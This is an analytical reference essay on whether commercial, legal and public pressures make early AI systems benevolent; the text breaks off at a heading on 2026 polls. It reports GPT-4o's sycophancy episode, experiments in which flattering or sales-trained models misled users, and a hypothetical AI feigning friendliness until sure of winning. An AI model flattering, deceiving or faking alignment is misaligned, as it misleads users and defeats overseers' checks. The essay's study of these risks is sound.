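# Would the need for social acceptance make early AI systems benevolent?

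## The claim and the conditions it depends on

A common forecast is that the first widely used AI systems will behave well because bad behavior would hurt their developers. A system that harms or frightens people loses customers, victims sue the developer, and legislators restrict or ban the product. Developers anticipate this, so they build systems that cooperate with users and leave bystanders alone. This account doesn't require developers to be virtuous, since a company that cares only about profit would do roughly what a conscientious one would.

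The same profit motive also supports the opposite forecast. A developer that skips safety work gets to market sooner, some buyers prefer to be told they are right, and armed forces pay for machines that obey. Which pressure is stronger is largely an empirical question, but answering it requires defining a few terms first.

Early AI systems, here, are those that companies sell and deploy while people can still inspect, refuse, correct and replace them. Today's systems are included. The restriction matters because the argument depends on people's power to refuse. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling very capable AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) expect that power to erode because replacing the systems gets harder as people hand over more decisions to them, even if the systems are no longer subservient. Social acceptance is the willingness of buyers,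 citizens, workers, courts and officials to allow the use of a technology. It gives a developer its licence to operate, meaning the formal permits and informal tolerance it needs to do business. A selection pressure is anything that makes systems with one trait more likely than others to be trained further, released, sold or imitated.

### Behaviour and disposition

"Benevolent" can describe an AI system's behaviour or its disposition. Behaviour is benevolent if it serves users and does not harm third parties, whatever its cause. A benevolent disposition is a stable tendency to act that way even when nobody is watching, or when causing harm would be advantageous. Customers, judges and journalists see only behaviour, so social acceptance can affect disposition only indirectly.

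In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview for Wired magazine, the roboticist Hans Moravec describes how a household robot of about 2030 might reason. Its internal language would include a statement that it must be careful with some object because the object is valuable to its owner, who will be angry if it breaks. The owner benefits from this care, but the robot's stated reason depends on the owner's anger, so that reason no longer applies when the owner would never find out about the damage.

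People show something similar. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall describes an experiment in a Newcastle University department that sold coffee on the honour system. The price sheet carried a picture of flowers in some weeks and a pair of eyes in others, and the psychologists collected nearly three times as much money in the weeks with the eyes. One department's coffee sales are thin evidence for anything general, but it seems fair to conclude, as Hall does, that human honesty switches on and off in response to rather crude cues.

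Good behaviour still has value when it depends on being observed. A colleague who pays for coffee only under a pair of painted eyes has still paid. If developers log and review most of what an early system does, behaviour under observation may be most of its behaviour. The difference between behaving well when observed and behaving well regardless starts to matter when someone uses a clean record as evidence about situations it does not cover, such as those in which a system has more power or less supervision.

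### Where selection acts

Selection can act on an AI system in training, at release, at purchase, and when developers copy its traits into the next model.

In training, developers (or automated graders they have written) score the system's outputs and adjust the system so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Moravec described much the same process to Platt, in which separate programs monitor a robot and generate reward and punishment signals that "shape its character". The public does not take part at this stage, so developers guess what will offend customers or lead to legal action and build those guesses into the scores.

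Release is a single decision about a whole system. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of the safety team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned its chief executive Dario Amodei in mid-February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then days from release, could help someone create biological weapons without the right safeguards. Competitors were rushing out their own models at the time. The public did not yet have Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so no customer had complained about it and no court had ruled on it. Any restraint at that point had to come from people inside the company anticipating what might follow.

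When people buy AI systems, the kinds they choose become more common. Hall argues that AIs will end up with motivations that lead to more AIs like themselves, even if that means only being useful enough for people to buy more of them. This favours systems that are useful to whoever pays for them. People who are harmed by a system but were never its customers can't respond by refusing to buy it.

Copying makes the effects of this pressure accumulate. Developers build each new model with the data and methods of the last one, and competitors imitate whatever sold. Hall compares the exchange of learned traits between AIs to bacteria swapping plasmids, small loops of DNA that can carry a useful gene from one strain to another. Corrections can spread this way much faster than a breeder could spread docility through a line of dogs, but so can flaws that nobody has noticed.

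The same trait can help a system at one of these points and hurt it at another. For example, a system that declines many requests may please the staff who approve releases but then sell badly.

### From robot companies to a business thesis

Moravec (1993) worked out an early version of the idea in detail in *The Age of Robots*. He expected fully automated companies by the middle of the twenty-first century and thought that law, taxes and consumer demand would shape them. Robots living among people would be consumer products, which their makers would style and program to please. Most of a company's income would come from "choosy human customers", and competition or legal action could put a company out of business, as they can now.

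But Moravec relied on legislation, rather than customers, to give the companies a benevolent disposition. Voters would write the law (robots would have no vote), and engineers would build it into the companies' controlling software. Reasoning modules would work out what a company could do, and much simpler conditioning modules would define which outcomes were desirable. The public would require the conditioning modules to include something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human-rights and antitrust provisions and weightings to settle conflicts between them. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat, though Moravec allowed that it might interpret the laws creatively until it had been tuned to follow their intended spirit. Further clauses would oblige lawful companies to act together against rogue ones, by withholding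 services or by force.

The customers in Moravec's essay are a less reassuring influence. Ordinary goods become too cheap to earn much, so companies must keep inventing new ones for increasingly jaded buyers, which leads them to build ever more accurate models of human psychology. Moravec expected them to manipulate people "with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers", simply as part of the job. Customer demand therefore makes the robots manipulative as well as pleasant. He also noted that voters' power is limited, because a community that taxes the companies too heavily drives them away.

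Platt asked whether companies programmed both to obey the law and to compete would look for loopholes, as businesses do now. Moravec pointed to the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people created it. He also said that control would end if a company failed and left a research division unsupervised in space, and that the result would be "superintelligent wildlife". In the essay, the built-in laws of such orphaned companies lose significance as the companies redesign themselves without voters. He still expected some decency to survive, because entities with very long lives and memories do better business if they have a reputation for decency.

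J. Storrs Hall, whose book *Beyond AI* (2007) contains the chapter already mentioned, bases much of his case on that last thought. Hall says that military and corporate sponsors pay for much of the most advanced research. The military strongly objects to machines that question orders on moral grounds, and a company's top goal is probably its own financial benefit. He therefore expects corporate AIs to be "aggressive, opportunistic, and selfish" at first, and military ones to have "different but equally disturbing motivations". He argues that repeated dealings will improve their behavior. He points to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs met repeatedly and could cooperate or cheat each time. A program that cooperated with other cooperators prospered. AIs should be better at this than people are, because they can keep track of far more partners and,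 having no fixed lifespan, cannot count on dying before anyone discovers what they did.

Hall thinks honesty benefits AIs in the long run. This supports the claim about early systems less than his optimism suggests, since early systems belong to the short run, when he expects the selfish ones. His mechanism also works mainly between AIs. It needs parties who can recognise and punish cheats, and Hall himself warns that AIs may differ so widely in ability that the pressure towards mutual help disappears. The same gap could leave a human customer unable to detect or punish cheating by a much more capable system.

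The economist Robin Hanson in effect asks only that AIs behave well, not that they be benevolent. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise him, people should worry mainly about whether AIs are law-abiding enough to respect human property. An AI's ultimate aims matter much less if its best way of getting what it wants is an exchange that both sides accept. Humans might then live as retired people do today, keeping wealth that younger workers could in principle band together and take. This arrangement only works while the institutions that make harm unprofitable stay in place.

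Sotala and Yampolskiy raise several objections to schemes of this kind. An AI could ruin people without violating their property rights, by selling them something addictive or talking them into a series of bad trades. An AI with the wrong goals could pretend to behave for as long as society was trying to socialise it. Gains from trade would not guarantee that people could earn a living, either. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage at which a horse could still find work no longer covered its feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that legal integration needs strong enforcement, that the enforcers would eventually have to be reliable AIs, and that the whole approach works only if capability rises slowly. The objection about enforcers has little force for early AI systems, defined here as those that human inspectors can still keep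 up with, but the objection about harmful but lawful sales already applies.

Bryan Caplan, also an economist, thought any danger would come from governments. In a March 2016 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superhuman AI would be dangerous by default, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerously "un-nice", but only because many governments will build them that way on purpose, and this scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. He did not explain why private developers would do better. The obvious explanation is the buyer's veto, which a government building weapons for its own use does not face.

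Caplan's position has a gap, however. He also accepted Yudkowsky's premise that an AI with an indifferent goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would try to persuade its programmers that it was friendly and would give no sign of trouble until it was almost certain of winning. Such a system would get through training, release and purchase without showing any problem, even if no government intended harm. Caplan's calm therefore depends on his rejection of another premise, that AIs might gain capability very rapidly. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked him whether he thought such a machine would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, expected it never to get much smarter, or thought it improbable unless governments made it deliberately.

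Today the claim circulates as a business thesis, above all at Anthropic. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports Dario Amodei's view that the way his company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes his sister, the company's president: "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". That is surely true, but it is weak support for the claim, because buyers do ask for lower prices, quicker answers and fewer refusals, and a developer may have to give up some safety to supply them. Fortune (2026) reports an interview in which Dario Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that Anthropic's safety work adds to it. If customers were paying for all of that work, it would not add to the pressure.

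### What has to happen for the pressure to work

Refusals, lawsuits and bans can improve AI systems only if four things happen in sequence: someone notices the harm, someone traces it to the system that caused it, the developer loses something as a result, and the correction carries over to later models.

Each step can fail on its own. Moravec's customers do not notice that they are being manipulated, because the product is designed to please them. Tracing fails when a person has acted on advice from two chatbots and a website and cannot tell which one misled her. The cost may fall on someone who is neither buyer nor seller, which economists call an externality, or the developer may pay a fine smaller than its profit. Carry-over is the easiest step to overlook. A developer may train a model not to give the particular answers that drew complaints, but leave the underlying tendency unchanged.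 The next model then behaves well in the cases that newspapers reported and badly in similar ones.

Because the steps form a chain, moderate reliability at each gives poor reliability overall. If each of the four steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds only about 24 per cent of the time. Anticipating penalties can make up for some of this, since a developer may fix a fault before anyone suffers from it. But the developer's expectation of a penalty comes from cases in which all four steps succeeded.

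The sequence also suits small, frequent harms, such as faulty answers, because people can learn from earlier cases how to prevent later ones, a chance they don't get with rare disasters.

### The developer's arithmetic

A formula helps to keep the pressures apart. It is this reference's own and comes from none of the writers above:

expected profit = m·D(v) − c(s) − q·p(s)·min(H, A) − k·p(s)·V − R(s)

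Here s is safety effort, the resources and forgone sales that a developer accepts to make harm less likely, and v is the part of that effort buyers can see. Demand D depends on v, and m is the margin on each sale. The direct cost of the effort is c. The chance of serious harm is p, which falls as s rises. H is the size of the harm in money and A is the developer's assets; the formula takes the smaller of the two because a court cannot collect more than the developer has. The chance that the developer has to pay is q. If serious harm occurs, k is the chance that the developer loses its licence to operate, and V is the future profit that depends on that licence. R is the profit the developer loses when safety effort leads it to lose sales to rivals or refuse orders.

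The optimistic forecast is that D, q and k are large enough to make a high s the profitable choice, while the pessimistic forecast is that R outweighs them.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer chooses between low and high safety effort. Its margin is $10 per customer. Low effort brings 20 million customers and high effort 21 million, because buyers can see some of the difference. The chance of serious harm is 4 per cent with low effort and 1 per cent with high effort. The harm would cost $5 billion, and the developer has assets of $2 billion. The chance q that it would have to pay for the harm is 0.5. The chance k that it would lose its licence, and with it $1 billion of future profit, is 0.2.

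| $ million | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on sales, m·D(v) | 200 | 210 |
| Cost of effort, c(s) | −10 | −40 |
| Expected damages, q·p(s)·min(H, A) | −40 | −10 |
| Expected loss of licence, k·p(s)·V | −8 | −2 |
| Profit lost to rivals or refused orders, R(s) | 0 | −10 |
| **Expected profit** | **142** | **148** |

High effort earns $6 million more than low effort. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, perhaps because victims can rarely prove which system harmed them, and nothing else changes, low effort earns $174 million and high effort $156 million, so the developer cuts its safety work. The developer also cuts it if q stays at 0.5 but R for high effort rises from 10 to 30 because a competitor has launched a less cautious product. High effort then earns $128 million and low effort $142 million. The developer switches to low effort when q drops below 0.4 or R for high effort rises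 above 16, with the other unchanged.

The danger to the public is the same in all three cases. Moving from low to high effort directly costs $30 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion harm by three percentage points, an expected benefit of $150 million. The developer gains only $36 million of that benefit in the first case and $12 million when q is 0.1.

The damages term multiplies q by p, so halving the chance of having to pay saves a developer exactly as much in damages as halving the chance of harm. Contract terms that block lawsuits, or records that leave the cause of an accident unclear, can therefore be as good an investment as a safer system, and sometimes a cheaper one. The licence term contains p but not q, so it gives the developer a reason to reduce harm itself, but a strong one only if k and V are large.

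The formula also treats p as known, but a developer has to act on an estimate. If the estimate is too low, the developer will spend too little on safety even if courts and customers do everything right. Nothing in p distinguishes a benevolent system from one that would turn harmful as soon as people stopped checking it. The developer earns the same profit from either system if both have the same chance of causing harm over the period it plans for.

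## What buyers reward

Customers can pay extra only for safety they notice. In the formula above, demand depends on v, the part of a developer's safety effort that buyers can see. Two developers with the same v will therefore sell equally well, even if one has done three times as much safety work. How much demand rewards good behaviour thus depends on which kinds buyers can see, and when they see them.

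Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can judge a shirt before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. With a credence good, such as a car repair or medical treatment, she may never know how good it was, because she can't see what would have happened without it. An AI system has qualities of all three kinds. A buyer can read the price and the rules on data storage before signing. Within weeks she learns whether the code it writes runs. She may never learn whether it gave her good advice about her marriage, and she won't find out from ordinary use whether it would help a stranger make a weapon.

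In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less. In the extreme case, nobody trades.

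The same thing can happen to safety effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers would pay $30 a month for a carefully built assistant and $20 for a careless one. The careful one costs $24 a month to supply and the careless one $16. The extra care is worth having, since it costs $8 and buyers value it at $10. But if half the products are carefully built and buyers can't tell which, they will pay about $25 for any of them. The careful developer then earns $1 per customer and the careless one $9. The careful developer could raise its earnings to $9 by dropping the extra effort, and no customer would notice. Once fewer than 40 per cent of products are carefully built, the price falls below $24 and careful developers lose money on every sale.

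Akerlof listed some remedies, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. They help when they give buyers a reliable sign of quality or penalise sellers who mislead them. AI developers have brands to protect, and business customers often have staff who test what they buy, so the market need not unravel completely.

### Business customers and consumers

What buyers reward depends on who they are. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares four markets: businesses, consumers, governments, and developers' own internal use of their systems. It draws on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews with AI companies, corporate customers, investors and officials. It is therefore better evidence of what people in the industry believe about demand than of what firms chose when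 they compared two models.

Businesses look like the most promising private customers. According to CNAS, established firms are cautious about AI because they must comply with regulations and want to understand how a model works before giving it any authority over decisions. Their IT and cybersecurity departments also monitor it. An operator of critical infrastructure could face legal claims and lasting damage to its reputation if an AI system disrupted a vital service. Such a buyer pays for reliability, data security and a system that follows instructions, because it bears much of the harm when any of these fail. CNAS thinks this could lead developers to compete to show that their models are reliable and understandable.

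Differences in their customers may partly explain why developers talk differently about safety. Anthropic earns a substantial majority of its revenue from businesses, while OpenAI has depended more on consumers and projects that businesses will supply around 40 per cent of its revenue by 2030. Anthropic's president says that nobody asks for a less safe product, but her company's customers are the ones most likely to agree.

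Even these customers have trouble telling what they are buying. Developers publish a "model card" describing each new model's abilities and the tests it has undergone, but the cards differ from company to company and are mostly written for technical specialists. Independent evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI also write mainly for researchers. CNAS concludes that, as a result, a firm that wants a safe system may buy a riskier one than it intended, or buy nothing. Buying nothing is the missing trade that Akerlof described. Census Bureau surveys cited in the paper found that only 18 per cent of American businesses used AI for any business function, and legal and security teams sometimes forbid it or confine it to low-risk tasks. The customers who care most about safety may therefore spend the least, which leaves developers to earn more of their money from less careful customers.

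Buyers also have little time to discover a model's flaws. Within a few months of a leading model's release, a more capable one usually appears, along with a free alternative about as good as the original. If a flaw takes a year of use to discover, few people will still be buying the model by then, and the flaw can affect sales only if customers hold it against the developer's next model.

In the consumer market, much of the money comes from advertising, small subscriptions, shopping links and the sale of data, so developers try to attract as many users as possible and keep them engaged. A business renews a subscription if the product saves it money, but a product funded by advertising earns more when people spend longer with it, whether or not they benefit. CNAS expects consumers to demand less safety than businesses do. Consumers may worry that hackers will steal their personal information,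 but they worry less about whether the product makes cyberattacks easier in general. The history of other online services suggests that consumers also care little about knowing what a company does with their data.

The most lucrative market will have the most influence on what developers build, because companies that serve it gain revenue and market share, and rivals copy them. Developers have a reason to invest in reliability they can demonstrate if business customers dominate, but a stronger reason to invest in whatever makes people come back if consumers do.

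### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025 OpenAI used consumers' approval directly in training an update to GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT had offered since May 2024. The company regularly updated the model's personality and usefulness, partly through reinforcement learning, the training by scores described earlier. OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals, and for the April update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press.

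The result was sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company thought that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that approval from users had probably made the problem worse.

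Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while the rest kept the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Managers put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the update.

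The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat such problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

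The episode gives some support to the optimistic view. People noticed the fault, everyone knew which product had it, and the embarrassed developer corrected it within days. But the flattery was extreme. Users had approved of it one answer at a time, and the problem became obvious only when many people compared many conversations. Users might have gone on approving a milder version indefinitely.

Later events are harder to fit into the optimistic view. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that it restored the model only for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI, these customers said they needed more time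 to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, by its own count, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day. Users protested again. One admirer of GPT-4o wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made her or him feel it. Fortune (2026) reports that such users found the newer GPT-5.2 less in tune with them, partly because OpenAI had added safety guardrails to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

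A share of 0.1 per cent is a small minority, but it is a poor measure of how many people would have liked the model. Customers who didn't pay had lost access to it months earlier, and others may have used whatever model ChatGPT gave them. The minority also had disproportionate influence. OpenAI says that these users' feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also describe GPT-5.3 Instant as a response to users' views on tone and conversational flow. A model can be warm without flattering people, and experiments can test whether customers can tell warmth from flattery.

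### How people rate flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how often 11 AI models explicitly approved of what a user had done when given thousands of requests for personal advice. One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used 2,000 cases in which the forum had decided that they were, and the models sided with the user in 51 per cent of them. The version of GPT-4o tested was from November 2024, well before the April update, so we can't assume that OpenAI's rollback of that update fixed this more ordinary kind of flattery.

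They then ran two experiments on how people react. In the first, 804 participants each read one of four accounts of quarrels based on the Reddit posts, imagined having written it, and received an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's conduct. In the second, which was closer to real use, another 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants then rated their own conduct and the AI, mostly on seven-point scales.

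In the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering version's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the imagined quarrels, flattery had a larger effect on people's judgment and about the same effect on their ratings of the AI. People there rated themselves 62 per cent more in the right and were 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship.

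The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title adds a third experiment, with 801 participants. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its advice worse, but flattery changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Labeling advice as AI-generated seems to offer little protection. The approval changed people's judgment and a friendlier tone did not, which suggests that a developer could keep the warmth people asked for without the flattery.

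Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the flattering and critical versions as equally objective, so they apparently could not tell when a particular response was flattering them. One reason is that the models seldom say outright that the user is right. Asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied in neutral, faintly academic language that his unconventional actions seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know in general that AI models flatter, but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more dogmatic about morals. The credence-good problem is severe here because the defect that buyers fail to notice also raises their opinion of the product.

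The experiments compared flattery with an AI instructed to find the user's conduct unacceptable, so some of the preference may be a dislike of being scolded. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version to compare, and say that participants tended to take neutral replies as approval anyway. The participants were also Americans who only stated what they would do. They weren't asked to pay, and the researchers didn't check whether they came back. OpenAI's A/B test partly addresses this because it involved real users of a product, and they too seem to have liked the flattering version.

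The 2025 version of the paper suggests that preferences might change if people could see the flattery, just as we stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. By 2026 the researchers doubted that market forces alone would solve the problem and recommended that regulators require sycophancy tests before release.

### Models trained to win customers

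In those experiments the flattered user was also the customer. But the customer is often a business that uses an AI system on other people, for instance to write advertisements. Such a business wants the system to produce sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models for goals of this kind and measured how the training affected the models' honesty.

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning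 messages. In a second version of the training, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate AI model compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading claims, and human evaluators checked how accurate that model was.

The results for text feedback are below. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained version exceeded 50 per cent, in percentage points. "Deceptive messages" means misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

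| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +27% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% | −29% |

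Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. The false claims tended to be small. A pitch for a watch case described it as soft silicone, a detail missing from the product description. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the figure in the article was at least 78.

The percentages in El and Zou's abstract sound more alarming than the figures in the table, partly because they are relative increases from low starting points. A 40 per cent rise can mean four more misleading pitches in a thousand. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs a gain from one model or training method with a rise in deception from another. For example, it lists a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation, but the training that produced that gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent.

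The link between winning and lying is also looser than the paper's title implies. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Some of the deception may be a side effect of writing more vivid and specific copy. This hardly matters to a company deciding what to deploy, since it sees the rise in sales and may not check for deception. The gain does seem to carry over to people. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of pitches, the participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

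The simulated customers only chose between two pitches. They never received the watch case, so they couldn't discover that it wasn't silicone, return it and avoid the seller in future. Training on purchases minus returns might have discouraged that lie, but it would not discourage a false death toll or a distorted account of a rival candidate, which most readers never check. The experiment is therefore a fair model of markets in which people judge a message before acting on it or not at all, but it is too pessimistic about markets in which they later find out whether it was true.

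### Exploiting cooperative machines

An owner might also have reason to avoid a benevolent system because other people may take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Bahrami and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either a human or an AI partner. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, both players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they returned its cooperation less often than a human's and exploited it more.

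Suppose a company wants an agent to negotiate for it. A cooperative agent earns $10 on a deal if the other side also cooperates and loses $10 if the other side exploits it, while a hard bargainer earns $2 either way. The cooperative agent earns more on average if fewer than 40 per cent of the people it meets exploit it. Suppose also that people exploit a cooperative human 30 per cent of the time and a cooperative machine 50 per cent of the time (these numbers are all invented). The human then earns an average of $4 a deal and the machine earns nothing, so the company would do better to choose a cooperative agent if it hires a person and a hard bargainer if it buys a machine.

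A buyer could instead disguise the machine as a person, which would bring back the better treatment but require lying. It could also buy a machine that cooperates only with people who cooperate in return, like the successful programs in Axelrod's tournaments, but this works best when the same parties meet repeatedly and recognise each other. A machine that deals once with each of a million strangers gains little by retaliating unless the strangers share information. The participants in these experiments played for modest stakes, and people may have changed how they treat AI since 2021. Still, the result weakens the hopeful assumption that a machine's kindness will earn its owner goodwill.

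### Where alignment sells

One reply is that a badly behaved AI system is a bad product. AI researchers call a system aligned when it does what its developers or users intend, which is also what customers want. A raw language model that wanders off the subject or insults the user is worth little. Training it on human ratings costs money but turns it into something people will pay for. For a company that sells literature searches to scientists, accuracy is part of the product rather than a separate safety expense.

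The argument gets stronger as customers hand over longer tasks. A customer can easily read a single paragraph before using it, but if she gives an AI agent a day's work on her company's software and has to check every step, she loses most of the benefit. She wants to know that the agent will stay within its instructions, leave the customer database alone and report honestly on what it failed to do. Trustworthiness then becomes a large part of the product's value, and a developer that can prove its agent is trustworthy can charge for it.

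But alignment with the customer covers only some of the traits that make a system benevolent.

| Trait | When the buyer finds out | Who suffers if the system lacks it | What demand does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions | At once | The buyer | Rewards it strongly |
| Gets code and figures right | After use, if someone checks | Mostly the buyer | Rewards it |
| Keeps the buyer's data secure | After a breach, if then | The buyer and its customers | Rewards it among businesses, less among consumers |
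| Tells users unwelcome truths | Often never | The user and people close to them | Often penalises it |
| Deals honestly with the buyer's own customers | When complaints or returns arrive | Those customers | Rewards it only if the deceit comes to light |
| Refuses to help with harmful requests | At once, as a refusal | Strangers | Penalises it among users who make them |
| Behaves the same when nobody is watching | Perhaps only after a disaster | Anyone | Barely affects it |

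The reply holds for the first three traits, most clearly for business customers. This concession matters because systems that follow instructions and don't break things cause fewer accidents. Whether the reply holds for telling unwelcome truths depends on the buyer. A fund manager loses money if her AI agrees with a bad idea, so she may learn to value one that argues. A person who wants comfort after a quarrel with a friend may follow an AI's agreeable advice, lose the friendship, and never connect the two.

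Instruction-following also conflicts with some of the other traits. A perfectly obedient system does what a fraudster tells it. A refusal looks like a fault in the product to the fraudster, and also to an honest customer whose innocent request resembles his. Developers can lose fewer honest customers by making refusals more accurate, and that work pays for itself. Refusing the fraudster loses money unless a scandal, a lawsuit or a regulator would cost the developer more than his fees.

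### Harm to people who never bought anything

Cheng and colleagues studied conversations in which a participant talked to an AI about a quarrel with someone who was not present. The participant felt better and became less willing to apologise. The other person might have gone without an apology as a result, but had no part in choosing or rating the AI. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person.

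Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of people outside the sale, even when that safety is cheap. Suppose a developer with a million subscribers has a safeguard that costs $5 million a year. It prevents $1 of harm to each subscriber and $20 million of harm to strangers, so it is worth about four times its cost. If the developer raises the annual price by $5 to cover it, a subscriber who thinks only of herself gets $1 of benefit for her $5 and has a reason to leave for a cheaper rival. Even a subscriber who cares a great deal about strangers has little reason to pay, because her own $5 will hardly affect whether the developer keeps the safeguard.

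Some people act on such concerns anyway, like the users who switched chatbots over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But they need to have heard about the issue and to have an alternative they like nearly as well. Business customers take outsiders into account mainly when a law or the risk of bad publicity makes them.

An AI system that a developer keeps for its own use has no customers. CNAS points out that such systems escape much of the outside scrutiny that products receive, and that developers may see less need for guardrails on a system they never plan to release. Its example is a biotech company that secretly uses its own AI to automate research and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. The people who would catch the disease could not have refused to buy the system, because it was never for sale.

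## How public opinion and publicised accidents restrain developers

People who never buy an AI system can still penalise its developer for the harm it does. They can vote, object to a building permit or refuse to work for the company. In the formula, these responses mainly affect k, the chance that the developer loses its licence to operate after serious harm. They can make up for weak courts, but only if they are very likely. In the earlier example, where the developer has only a one-in-ten chance of paying damages, k must rise from 0.2 to above 0.8 before high safety effort becomes the more profitable choice.

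Public pressure on developers builds in stages. An accident or grievance becomes public, opinion shifts, and then someone with power over the developer acts. A legislator drafts a restriction, an official withdraws a permit, employees protest, or investors sell their shares. The process can go through every stage, as it did when California suspended the permit of the driverless-car company Cruise and when the public turned against nuclear power.

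Public pressure on developers may never form if accidents stay secret. When an AI system misbehaves in a company's own tests, there may be no outside witness, and when damage occurs elsewhere, often only the developer's records can link it to the system that caused it. Even when the public is concerned, voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, so a legislator can safely ignore an opinion that most people hold but few vote on. Pressure is also weaker when people rely on a product at work or think their country needs it, because they don't want officials to take it away. Finally, officials may respond in a way that burdens careful and careless developers equally, which gives neither a reason to take more care.

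### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

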